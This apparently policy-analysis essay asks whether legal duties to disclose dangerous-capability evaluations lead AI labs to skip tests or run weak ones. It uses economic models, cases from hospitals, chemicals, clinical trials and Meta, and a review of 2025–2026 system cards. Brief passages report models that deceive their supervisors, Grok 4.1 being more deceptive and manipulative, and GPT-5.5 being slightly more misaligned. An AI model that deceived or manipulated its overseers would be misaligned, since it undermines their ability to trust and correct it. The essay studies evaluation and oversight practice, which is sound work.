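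The other condition also looks doubtful for AI, since a lab knows far more than outsiders about a model it has trained. Bar-Gill and Porat illustrate this situation with a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. A surveyor could find out, but the owner would have to show buyers the report. Owners with good reason to expect water skip the survey so that buyers will assume their houses are average. Owners who expect a dry house pay for surveys of little use to distinguish their houses from the rest. The duty to disclose therefore discourages surveys of the houses most likely to need repair.

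In their basic model, compulsory disclosure is still better because under a voluntary rule buyers never learn of the water and can't treat it. That advantage can disappear if the seller can make repairs before the sale. Labs can likewise fix a model before releasing it, and a private test gives them enough information to do so.

### The decision in numbers

For example, a lab might think there is a 0.3 chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. A test that always gives the right answer costs 1, fixing a known problem costs 10, and leaving a problem unfixed costs the lab 40 on average, through lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs.

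| | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results stay private | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Test |
| Lab must publish a bad result, at a further cost of 30 | 1 + 0.3 × (10 + 30) = 13 | 12 | Don't test |
| Same duty, but a clean result earns the lab 2 | 13 − 0.7 × 2 = 11.6 | 12 | Test |
| Same duty, no gain from a clean result, but a penalty of 2 for not testing | 13 | 12 + 2 = 14 | Test |

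The duty to publish leads the lab not to test, even though testing would otherwise save it 8. The lab stops testing once publication costs more than about 26.7, nearly three times the cost of the fix, so it would still test if the reaction to bad news were milder. Not testing saves the lab only 1 but leaves a 0.3 chance that a dangerous capability goes unfixed. If that capability would cost the public a further 200, the expected loss to the public is 60.

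A small incentive would also be enough to make the lab test again, either a penalty above 1 for not testing or a gain of more than about 1.4 from a clean result. These thresholds are low because a known problem costs 40 in total when it must be published, the same as an unfixed one, so the lab's decision depends only on the price of the test. If publication cost 60, the cost of testing would rise to 22, and the penalty would have to exceed 10.

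The decision also depends on how likely the lab thinks danger is. If it gains 2 from a clean result, it tests only when it puts the chance of danger below 0.5. At 0.6, testing costs 1 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 2 = 24.2 and not testing costs 24, so it doesn't test. Labs with the most reason to test therefore prefer not to, like Bar-Gill and Porat's homeowners.

### Whether a lab can stay ignorant

Choosing not to test works only if the lab can avoid learning the answer another way, which is difficult with hacking. A company that sells a programming model constantly measures how well the model programs, and finding a flaw in software is often the first step towards exploiting it. OpenAI learned something about its agents from the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and skipping a test wouldn't have prevented that.

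Labs can more easily remain ignorant about the risk of biological weapons. Ordinary biology questions test whether a model knows the subject, but finding out whether it would help a novice in a laboratory requires a trial with people. Such trials are slow, expensive and, as Anthropic found, sometimes inconclusive. A lab that doesn't run one may suspect that its model would help, but have no result that it would be required to report.

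The law also limits a lab's freedom not to test. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could also regulate the testing perfectly. The EU partly regulates it by requiring labs to run tests, whereas SB 53 holds labs only to their own promises. For a lab that sells in both the EU and California, not testing at all is therefore realistic mainly for risks outside the European list.

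Outsiders may also run the test themselves. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, found that companies have a reason to test rivals' products for violations, because a proven violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. In their model, relying on competitors works well when an industry has a moderate number of companies with strong brands and high-quality products. That description seems to fit frontier AI, but SB 53 doesn't give California the power to block an AI model, so an American lab would gain less from exposing a rival than the companies in the paper do.

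Outsiders also face a technical obstacle because they normally test the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards. If the lab has released the weights, outsiders can retrain the model not to refuse. Otherwise, only the lab can provide a version without refusals. Outsiders generally begin testing after release, unless the lab invites them in earlier.

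Even so, a small chance of discovery can change the lab's decision. Suppose that outsiders finding the dangerous capability would cost the lab the same 30 as publishing it. Not testing would then cost 12 + 0.3 × r × 30, where r is the chance that outsiders find the capability. This exceeds the 13 that testing would cost once r is above one in nine. A lab therefore has the most reason to skip testing for models it uses only in-house, where r is close to zero.

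### What a bad result costs and earns

The cost of 30 for publishing a bad result is the least certain number in the example. In the economists' models, bad news lowers demand because buyers expect to suffer the harm. But a dangerous capability often comes with a useful one. A model that can break into networks can also help a security team find weaknesses in its own network, so news of this skill advertises the model. If a bad result attracted business worth 5 to the lab, the net cost of publishing would fall to 25 and the cost of testing to 11.5, which is less than 12.

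OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary "High" rating, and Anthropic made a declaration to investors about automated research. Neither company acted as if it had to avoid such a finding whatever the consequences. But customers pay for programming and research skills, so one would least expect labs to avoid findings about them.

Showing that a model can help a novice make a virus, or that it deceives the people who supervise it, has much less commercial value than showing that it can hack. If labs avoid any tests, they will probably avoid these before tests of hacking. California exempts deception provoked in a test from incident reporting, which slightly weakens the reason to avoid looking for it.

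The consequences of a finding can also hurt a lab more than the publicity does, as with the possible pause under Anthropic's old policy. A reporting law that doesn't require a response to a bad result, such as SB 53, should therefore deter testing less than a rule that automatically halts a release.

The gain from a clean result may be smaller than the example assumes. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news leads companies to publish less good news. When investors expect the law to make companies disclose bad news, they find silence reassuring, so companies have less need to publish good news. If readers of a system card likewise assume that a lab would have mentioned any serious danger, a lab that never tested also benefits from that assumption. The gain could then fall from 2 to below 1.4, and the lab in the example would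 stop testing again.

### Ignorance as a legal defence

Lawyers sometimes worry that a test creates evidence against the company that ran it. Whether skipping the test protects the company depends on the rule a court applies, and Polinsky and Shavell compare two. Under one of them, strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was and whether or not it knew of the danger. Customers then expect compensation and stop caring about the risk, so a duty to disclose doesn't change how much the company tests.

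Under negligence, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every company takes the required care and never pays, so the incentive to avoid testing is as strong as it would be without liability. But the model assumes that care is taken during manufacturing, before the company learns how harmful the product is. If a court decided that a careful developer would have tested, failing to test would itself be a lack of care. Ignorance probably helps a lab more against the accusation that it knew of a danger and released the AI model anyway than against an accusation of carelessness.

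A lab that is required to run a test can't defend itself by saying it has no evidence of danger, because skipping the test is itself a violation, whatever the model can do. Where only SB 53 applies, a lab that hasn't promised to run the test can skip it and truthfully say it has no evidence of danger. But it may struggle to show that a more confident statement was reasonable when it hadn't tested.

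A disclosure duty also has to be enforceable to discourage testing, because the reason to skip a test is the fear of being caught with an unpublished result. If a lab thought nobody would ever find its records, it would do better to run the test, fix the problem and keep quiet. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a company has a result, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

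### Running a weak test instead

Besides testing thoroughly or not at all, a lab can run a test with such poor elicitation that it is likely to miss the danger. The lab can then report a reassuring number instead of leaving a gap that a regulator or a careful reader may notice.

Add a weak test to the example. It costs 1, like the strong one, but catches only a third of dangerous models. When results stay private, it is a bad choice, costing the lab 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 10, compared with 4 for the strong test. Once the lab has to publish bad results, and a clean one earns 2, the order changes:

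- no test costs 12
- the strong test costs 11.6
- the weak test costs 1 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 − 0.9 × 2 = 11.2.

The weak test is the lab's best option even though it is no cheaper to run, because it produces a clean result nine times out of ten instead of seven. A penalty of 2 for not testing raises the cost of not testing to 14, but the weak test is still the best option. A rule against skipping tests could therefore give the public results that look complete but contain little information.

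This outcome depends on readers giving a clean result the same credit whether the test was weak or strong. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, by Gill and Sgroi, describes the trade-off for a company choosing who reviews its product before launch. A soft test is easier to pass, but passing a tough one is more persuasive. If readers could see how little elicitation the weak test involved and gave the lab no credit for passing it, the weak test's cost would rise to 13 and the lab would choose the strong test.

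In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied a seller who secretly chooses a test and then decides whether to publish the result. Each test sometimes gives no usable result, and nobody can check the seller's claim that this happened. They compare the seller to a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. The student mentions an encouraging reply but hides a rejection, because employers can't tell a hidden rejection from a paper still under review.

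They conclude that sellers choose pass/fail tests that are too easy. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all tests give no usable result. The seller will set the pass mark at about 41, the quality that buyers expect from a silent seller. Any product above 41 gains from a pass, so a higher mark would only turn useful passes into failures. Buyers would prefer a mark of about 62, which minimizes the average squared error in their estimates of quality. A regulator can therefore improve buyers' information by setting a minimum standard.

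Poor elicitation has much the same effect as a low pass mark, since only the most obviously dangerous models fail. But DeMarzo and colleagues found that sellers prefer accurate tests that usually produce a result, so their theory predicts easy tests rather than careless ones. Their model also allows sellers to hide failures, which a disclosure duty forbids labs to do. A lab under that duty could still report that a trial was inconclusive, perhaps because it had too few participants to show a clear difference, and readers would struggle to tell whether the lab kept the trial small to avoid a clear result or because of its budget.

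A lab can run weak tests without a strategic motive. Haste and inexperience are enough to explain the poor elicitation in some of Anthropic's early evaluations, which no law required it to report. Showing deliberate avoidance would take more evidence, such as a lab using strong elicitation to measure a model's commercially useful skills and much weaker elicitation to test the same model for danger.

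## What happened to testing in other industries

Hospitals, drug researchers and chemical plants had to report on themselves long before AI labs did. Their records can show whether disclosure changed how people measured, while economic models can only predict whether it would. None of these industries closely resembles AI, and some of the best-known studies provide weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest.

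### Blood clots and the hospitals that looked for them

After major surgery, a clot can form in a leg vein and travel to the lungs, where it can kill. American hospitals' clot rates are public, and patients can use them to choose a hospital. But some clots cause no symptoms, so a hospital finds those only if it scans for them.

Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients, and 20 patients at each develop clots. One hospital scans anyone with a slightly swollen leg and finds 14 of the clots. The other scans only patients with severe symptoms and finds 5. The second hospital looks almost three times as safe, although 15 of its patients have untreated clots.

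*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found this pattern in real hospitals. The researchers used claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals, and sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. The group that scanned least ran 32 scans per 1,000 patients and had 5.0 clots per 1,000. The group that scanned most ran 167 scans per 1,000 and had 13.5 clots per 1,000, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk.

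Two of the study's results make it unlikely that some hospitals scanned more only because more of their patients had clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often, yet had more clots (6.4 per 1,000, against 4.8 at the hospitals with the fewest such signs). The hospitals that scanned most also found only about one clot for every 12 scans, compared with one for every 6 at those that scanned least. If the only difference had been more patients with obvious symptoms, their scans should have found clots about as often. Most of the extra scans therefore found nothing, so more scanning isn't always better care.

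*Predictors of posttraumatic deep vein thrombosis* addresses the same objection with data on individual accident victims. After controlling for patients' own risk factors, it estimates that the odds of a reported clot were 2.16 times as high in trauma centres that screened patients. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.34.

These studies show that the public measure penalised hospitals for looking for clots, but not that hospitals responded by looking less. Bilimoria and colleagues compared hospitals over a single period, using data from before clot rates affected Medicare payments.

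The details of the measure also determine which scans help a hospital's score. The current federal indicator leaves out clots that a hospital records as present when the patient arrived, so a scan on the first day can keep a clot from counting against the hospital. A clot first found on the fifth day can only add to the count. Surti, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12*, studied 196 patients at one Los Angeles hospital who were scanned within 48 hours of admission and whose clots had counted against the hospital. The early scan had already found a clot in about a fifth of them. The researchers recommend early scans for high-risk patients, partly to make the indicator more accurate.

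### Infections and the case for fewer tests

There is more direct evidence that public scores influence how much hospitals test for infections. Medicare cuts payments by 1 per cent to hospitals that perform poorly on a set of complications, including several infections. *A business case for diagnostic stewardship* (Turbett, Daragiati and colleagues, 2026) advises hospitals on how to justify programmes that reduce unnecessary testing. It estimates that a stricter procedure for the gut infection *C. difficile* could cut tests by 33 per cent and reported cases by 75 per cent. It also estimates that five such programmes would save a typical 200-bed hospital about $2.5 million to $2.8 million in laboratory and treatment costs. Better scores would bring another $200,000 to $600,000, and the hospital's public safety grade would improve too.

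Many of these cuts have good medical reasons. *Diagnostic Stewardship for Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Madden, Weinstein and Sifri, 2018) explains that the official definition counted any positive *C. difficile* test from the fourth day in hospital, whether or not the patient's condition suggested an infection. Sensitive tests also pick up people who carry the bacterium harmlessly, and doctors may then give them antibiotics they don't need. Fewer tests can make the reported rate more accurate, but they can also miss people who are ill. Madden and colleagues found that studies of programmes to reduce testing had largely overlooked what happened to the patients who went untested. A falling infection rate therefore doesn't show whether a hospital prevented infections, stopped counting false ones or missed real ones.

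In *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a debate between specialists, opponents of the measure predict that if Medicare ties payments to all bloodstream infections that begin in hospital, hospitals would probably avoid blood tests, draw too little blood, or give antibiotics before taking the sample. The last two are like poor elicitation in AI testing, because the hospital still runs the test but is less likely to find an infection.

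The overall figures are consistent with the sceptics' view but don't prove it. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* cites a fall in the rate of the targeted complications from 99 to 86 per 1,000 discharges between 2014 and 2017. But deaths within 30 days did not fall after the penalties began, and rates of the targeted complications improved no more than rates of other complications. Hospitals may have found fewer complications without preventing more, or the improvement may have been real but part of a general trend.

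*Using hospital network-based surveillance for antimicrobial resistance as a more robust alternative* proposes that each hospital report drug-resistant infections in patients who had previously stayed at other hospitals, so that the hospital that finds an infection is not the one blamed for it. Hospitals could earn a reward for every case they found. The paper's calculations suggest that reports from 26 per cent of English hospitals would be enough to estimate the rates for all of them.

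### Heart surgery and the choice of patients

Surgeons can lower their death rates by choosing healthier patients, but not by looking less, because they can't avoid learning that a patient has died. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 fairly healthy people, of whom 1 per cent die, and 10 very ill people, of whom 15 per cent die. The overall death rate is 2.4 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the very ill patients, the rate falls to 1 per cent with no improvement in the surgery. Statisticians try to adjust for how ill patients are, but surgeons often know things about their patients that aren't in the databases.

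New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in these two states with trends elsewhere. It covered all older patients admitted with a heart attack, about 1.77 million people, as well as those who had a bypass. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack because it is an emergency, whereas most bypass operations are elective.

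After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4 to 5 per cent less ill on average than before, relative to those in other states, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The share of them who had bypass operations within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, on a base of 13.1 per cent, but all of the increase was among the healthier patients.

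Sicker patients did worse under the report cards. Among people hospitalised in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. One of the study's two main estimates also put their death rate 0.8 points higher, while the other showed no clear effect. One benefit was that very ill patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which the researchers treated as a sign of better care. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

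Earlier studies of New York had instead found dramatic improvements in the quality of care. Dranove and colleagues reply that those studies looked only at people who had the surgery, so a shift towards healthier patients could have produced some of the improvement. In one survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, although other surveys found little effect on decisions.

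The study covers only two states with report cards, and something else might have changed there in the same years. The main results on patient selection and on harm to sicker patients held up when the researchers compared the two states only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland. But the study followed New York for only four years after publication began, and Pennsylvania for two. A hospital can change which patients it accepts within weeks, while improving its surgery may take years, so the short period probably biases the study toward the pessimistic result.

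### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American law gave chemical manufacturers a reason not to find out whether their products caused cancer. People who sued had to show scientifically that the product had caused their illness, which might have appeared decades after exposure and might have had other causes. They usually had no evidence if the manufacturer had done no research, whereas any research it had done might have proved their case. Even an excellent testing programme did not reliably protect a company from lawsuits.

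Wagner supports this with figures from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. The council found no toxicity information for about 80 per cent of the 48,523 chemicals in commerce that didn't fall into a regulated category. The share was 25 per cent for drugs and 38 per cent for pesticides, both of which generally needed tests and official approval before sale. Manufacturers had tested chemicals with production of at least a million pounds a year no more often than the rest.

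The comparison suggests that companies test more when the law requires it, but it is weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits stopped them from testing when it was optional. In 1982, it cost $300,000 to $700,000 to study whether one chemical caused cancer or birth defects, customers rarely paid more for a tested product, and competitors could use the results for free. These reasons, which Wagner herself discusses, could explain much of the gap. Drugs also differ from industrial chemicals in many ways besides the law. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) still proposed that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

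A reporting law can also leave gaps. American right-to-know rules require plants to publish their releases of toxic chemicals, but exempt plants that make, process or use less than a set amount of the chemical. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10,000 kilograms a year. A plant that uses 10,100 kilograms and releases 500 has to report the 500. The next year it uses 9,900 kilograms, releases 490 and reports nothing. Its reported releases have fallen by 500 kilograms, although its actual releases have fallen by only 10.

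In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) used Massachusetts data to estimate that plants falling below the reporting threshold could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported toxic releases. She also found that sorting plants into four performance groups without accounting for the threshold could put them in the wrong group up to 45 per cent of the time. Both figures are upper limits, and neither shows that plants cut their use of a chemical to avoid reporting it. Some may have fallen below the threshold because they had found a safer process. The threshold leaves at least 60 per cent of the decline unexplained, so much of the improvement may have been real.

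### Clinical trials and the main outcome

Clinical trials provide the best evidence that disclosure rules can improve measurement. A trial of a heart drug can record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Even if the drug does nothing, each outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is 22 per cent. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can pick that one. Trial registration makes this harder because researchers must declare their main outcome on a public website in advance.

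*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

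Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. Without registration, researchers could have picked their main outcome after seeing the results and reported about half of the 25 as successes, close to the share before 2000.

The main objection is that registration coincides with everything else that changed around 2000 in this sample. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some of the alternative explanations. For example, 64 per cent of the later trials used a placebo, compared with 60 per cent of the earlier ones, so comparison with existing treatments didn't make success harder in the later trials. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had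 initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause.

Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so registration can't have influenced the decision to start them. It could only have made it harder to change the main outcome later. The study is therefore evidence about honest reporting and doesn't show whether disclosure discourages people from running trials.

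*Trials, tricks and transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) addresses that question with an economic model. It finds that a compulsory register of trials can lead companies to disclose every result even if publishing the results is voluntary, because a company invites suspicion if it stays silent about a trial the public knows took place. But companies that can't hide failures have less reason to run trials, as Polinsky and Shavell also found. The paper doesn't estimate how many trials this would prevent.

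The prediction seems to be contradicted by what happened after the United States extended compulsory publication of results to trials of unapproved products. Menghan Wang, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, found that companies and other sponsors started significantly more trials from about a year after the change. They seem to have learned from one another's failures. However, the growth came from trials of existing drugs, not novel ones. Companies may have been reluctant to risk a public failure with a new drug, or may have found it easier to follow others' published results. The total could also have risen even if companies decided not to run some trials.

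Weak enforcement may also have limited any deterrent effect. *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration can fine violators up to $10,000 a day for failing to report, but that agencies almost never impose penalties and compliance has stopped improving. A company that expects to hide a failed result without penalty has little reason to avoid running the trial.

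### Meta's research on children

The closest case in the technology industry is Meta's research on its social media and virtual reality products. In 2021 Frances Haugen leaked internal documents in which Meta's own researchers had found that Instagram could harm teenage girls' mental health. Years of congressional hearings followed, and the research became a serious liability for the company.

In September 2025, six current and former employees alleged that Meta had responded to the leak by restricting such research. *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025) reports their allegation that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, such as children and harassment, six weeks after the leak. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (AFP, 2025) reports their claim that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes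 vetoed studies to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users of virtual reality.

Some of the allegations describe deliberate decisions not to test. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes one whistleblower as saying that harms such as bullying and grooming in virtual reality were not researched. It also quotes guidance that researchers not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Others concern existing results. Sattizahn (2025), one of the two researchers who testified to the Senate, wrote that Meta erased evidence of harm to a child because it was "too risky", although the child's mother had consented to the interview and privacy law did not require the deletion.

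Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman, quoted in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She added that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had produced research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Savage, the other researcher who testified, called the response untruthful, while Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had never alleged a blanket ban. The two sides don't really contradict each other on that point, since a company can allow research on children in general and still block the studies most likely to cause trouble.

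A later court ruling strengthened part of the whistleblowers' account. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ordered Meta to disclose communications between its lawyers and researchers. She found that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to reduce Meta's potential liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection from legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

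Judges have disagreed about whether that exception applies. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that it did not cover certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). In July the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals let Williams's ruling stand. The court found no "clear and indisputable error", according to a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had argued for reversal. That is a weaker conclusion than agreeing with her. Williams had found only probable cause, so her ruling doesn't establish that Meta committed fraud.

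The rulings give good reason to believe that lawyers influenced what Meta's researchers wrote, but they contain much less evidence about how many studies never happened. There is also no comparison company that avoided a leak. A leak may have a different effect from a reporting law, because a company knows in advance what a law will require it to publish, while a leak can expose any document. If so, the fear of leaks and lawsuits could make a company avoid research even on subjects that no law requires it to report.

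### Which conditions apply to AI labs

The table sets out the conditions that seem to have mattered most in these cases, and whether AI labs face them too.

| Condition | Effect in other industries | How far it holds for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a problem counts against the finder, however hard others looked | Penalised hospitals that scanned more | Largely in California, where a lab need not describe its elicitation. Less in the EU, where the AI Office receives those details |
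| The organisation chooses what goes into its own score | Surgeons took healthier patients | Strongly. Labs choose the tasks and the number of attempts |
| Research can become evidence in court | Gave chemical makers reason to avoid tests and led Meta's lawyers to intervene | Mainly for harms to individual users, who can sue |
| The reporting threshold doesn't measure the harm | Exaggerated the fall in toxic releases | Strongly. The laws use training computation |
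| The law requires tests before sale | More testing of drugs and pesticides | In the EU. In California, only if the lab's framework promises tests |
| Researchers declare the main outcome in advance | Probably fewer false successes in heart trials | Partly. Labs publish capability thresholds, but need not publicly register each test |

In one respect, AI labs probably have less incentive than hospitals to avoid looking for problems. Medicare pays hospitals partly according to the complications they find, while neither California nor the EU pays a lab more for finding fewer dangerous capabilities. A lab's own framework can still make a finding burdensome, as Anthropic's earlier one did.

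The chemical comparison is also too pessimistic for some AI risks. It can take decades to link a chemical to cancer, but outsiders can start testing a model's hacking ability on the day of its release. The comparison is closer for biological weapons risks, which outsiders can't test for as easily.

Any distortion is also harder to detect in AI than in health care. Bilimoria and colleagues used Medicare's billing records to compare clots with scans, and Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records to see what happened to patients who never had surgery, so neither group had to rely on the scores that hospitals published. Researchers who study AI labs have no similar source. They can read the results that a lab reports, but they usually can't find out how many tests it ran, which ones it abandoned or how much effort it put into each.

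## What AI labs have tested and disclosed under the new duties

Comparing what a lab published about its models in 2025 and 2026 shows which tests it added, which it stopped mentioning, and whether it published results that made a model look dangerous. The comparison doesn't always show whether the lab changed its testing.

### Safety reports in 2025

Companies were becoming less open about their models as the legal duties began. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average of about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages cover different sets of companies, and the researchers had rewritten many of the criteria. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

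The index covers topics ranging from training data to a model's economic effects. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed that they had evaluated their models for safety, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than the rest, but mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies, so their scores are little evidence that the Code had improved their safety tests.

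Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs two websites on labs' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the labs' published results mostly failed to support their claims that the models were safe. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model matched or beat human experts on three of them, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to the dangerous level but not there yet, and didn't explain which results would have changed that conclusion. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with experts' scores.

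Stein-Perlman also criticised the labs' elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for one model, although the evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 out of an older Anthropic model. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Allowing several attempts can raise a score that much because a model needs to succeed only once. If it solves a task in one try out of five, it scores 20 per cent with a single attempt and 93 per cent with twelve. These examples show that a published score from 2025 may depend more on how the test was run than on what the model can do. They don't show how common poor elicitation was, because Stein-Perlman picked them for being bad.

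### System cards from 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. One of the six areas they graded, risk assessment, covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with people, independent review of the evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−.

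The grades are experts' opinions about what companies disclose. Each expert chose how to weight the items, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims. Its evidence sheets, which summarise the system card of each company's leading model, are more useful here. The table compares these summaries with earlier documents, mostly using Stein-Perlman's descriptions of those documents.

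| | 2025 | 2026 | Missing from the later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: four biology tests | GPT-5.5: seven biology tests, plus outside testing | Manipulation tests; trials with people |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: biology tests, including a trial with people; some hacking results without figures | Claude Opus 4.7: five kinds of biology and chemistry test; hacking results with figures; two manipulation scenarios | Trials with people |
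| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: six multiple-choice tests on weapons risks, plus open-ended probing by experts | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the report on Gemini 3 Pro: multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert probing, a study of manipulation | A new trial of help with biological weapons |
| Meta | Llama 4: biology and hacking tests, no results | Muse Spark: results on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control | Manipulation tests; trials with people |
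| xAI | Grok 4.1 (November): public benchmarks on biology, chemistry, hacking and deception | No newer card in the index | AI research tests; named outside testers |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all described more tests, or described them more fully, than in the earlier documents. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's performance on two of its biology tests with that of people who have doctorates. It also counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Meta changed the most. In 2025 it had said publicly only that it tested Llama 4 for these risks. For Muse Spark it published results and used eight outside firms, including Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

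Better reporting may explain some of the change at Meta, but it can't explain all of the changes at the other labs. Anthropic, for instance, tested Opus 4.7 on 1,507 tasks that involved finding known software weaknesses, and on exploiting crashes in the Firefox browser. Its transparency page has a heading for manipulation but leaves open whether Anthropic tested for it. The evidence sheet describes two such tests, one on voter suppression and one on political polarisation, which Anthropic ran on versions of the model without its usual refusals.

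Additional tests provide little information if models can solve nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's hacking challenges, solving so many that the results could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of one set of 35 challenges on a single attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this type and said it was looking for other measures. OpenAI added an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software. Both labs would have needed harder tests even without a reporting law.

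Some published tests also play no part in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported several tests of Opus 4.7's skill at AI research but didn't use them to decide whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It relied on the trend in its models' overall capabilities and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked with the model. That judgement may be better than a saturated benchmark, but people outside the company can't repeat it.

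Labs' efforts to draw out their models' full abilities improved unevenly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 only one attempt at each of 20 real problems that had delayed its researchers, but allowed 12 attempts on hacking tests. Google left out two of the seven tasks in its AI research benchmark because they needed internet access. Meta ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and described the results as a lower bound. The labs had practical reasons for these choices, but each choice makes the model look weaker than it might be.

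All five labs published at least one unfavourable result:

- OpenAI found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, though it found no severe cases.
- Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Opus 4.7 to be very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's early-warning level for hacking.
- Muse Spark reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.
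- Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor.

The labs that published these results were willing to disclose unfavorable findings. But a lab normally writes a system card only for a model it is about to release, so the cards leave out any result that led it to abandon a model.

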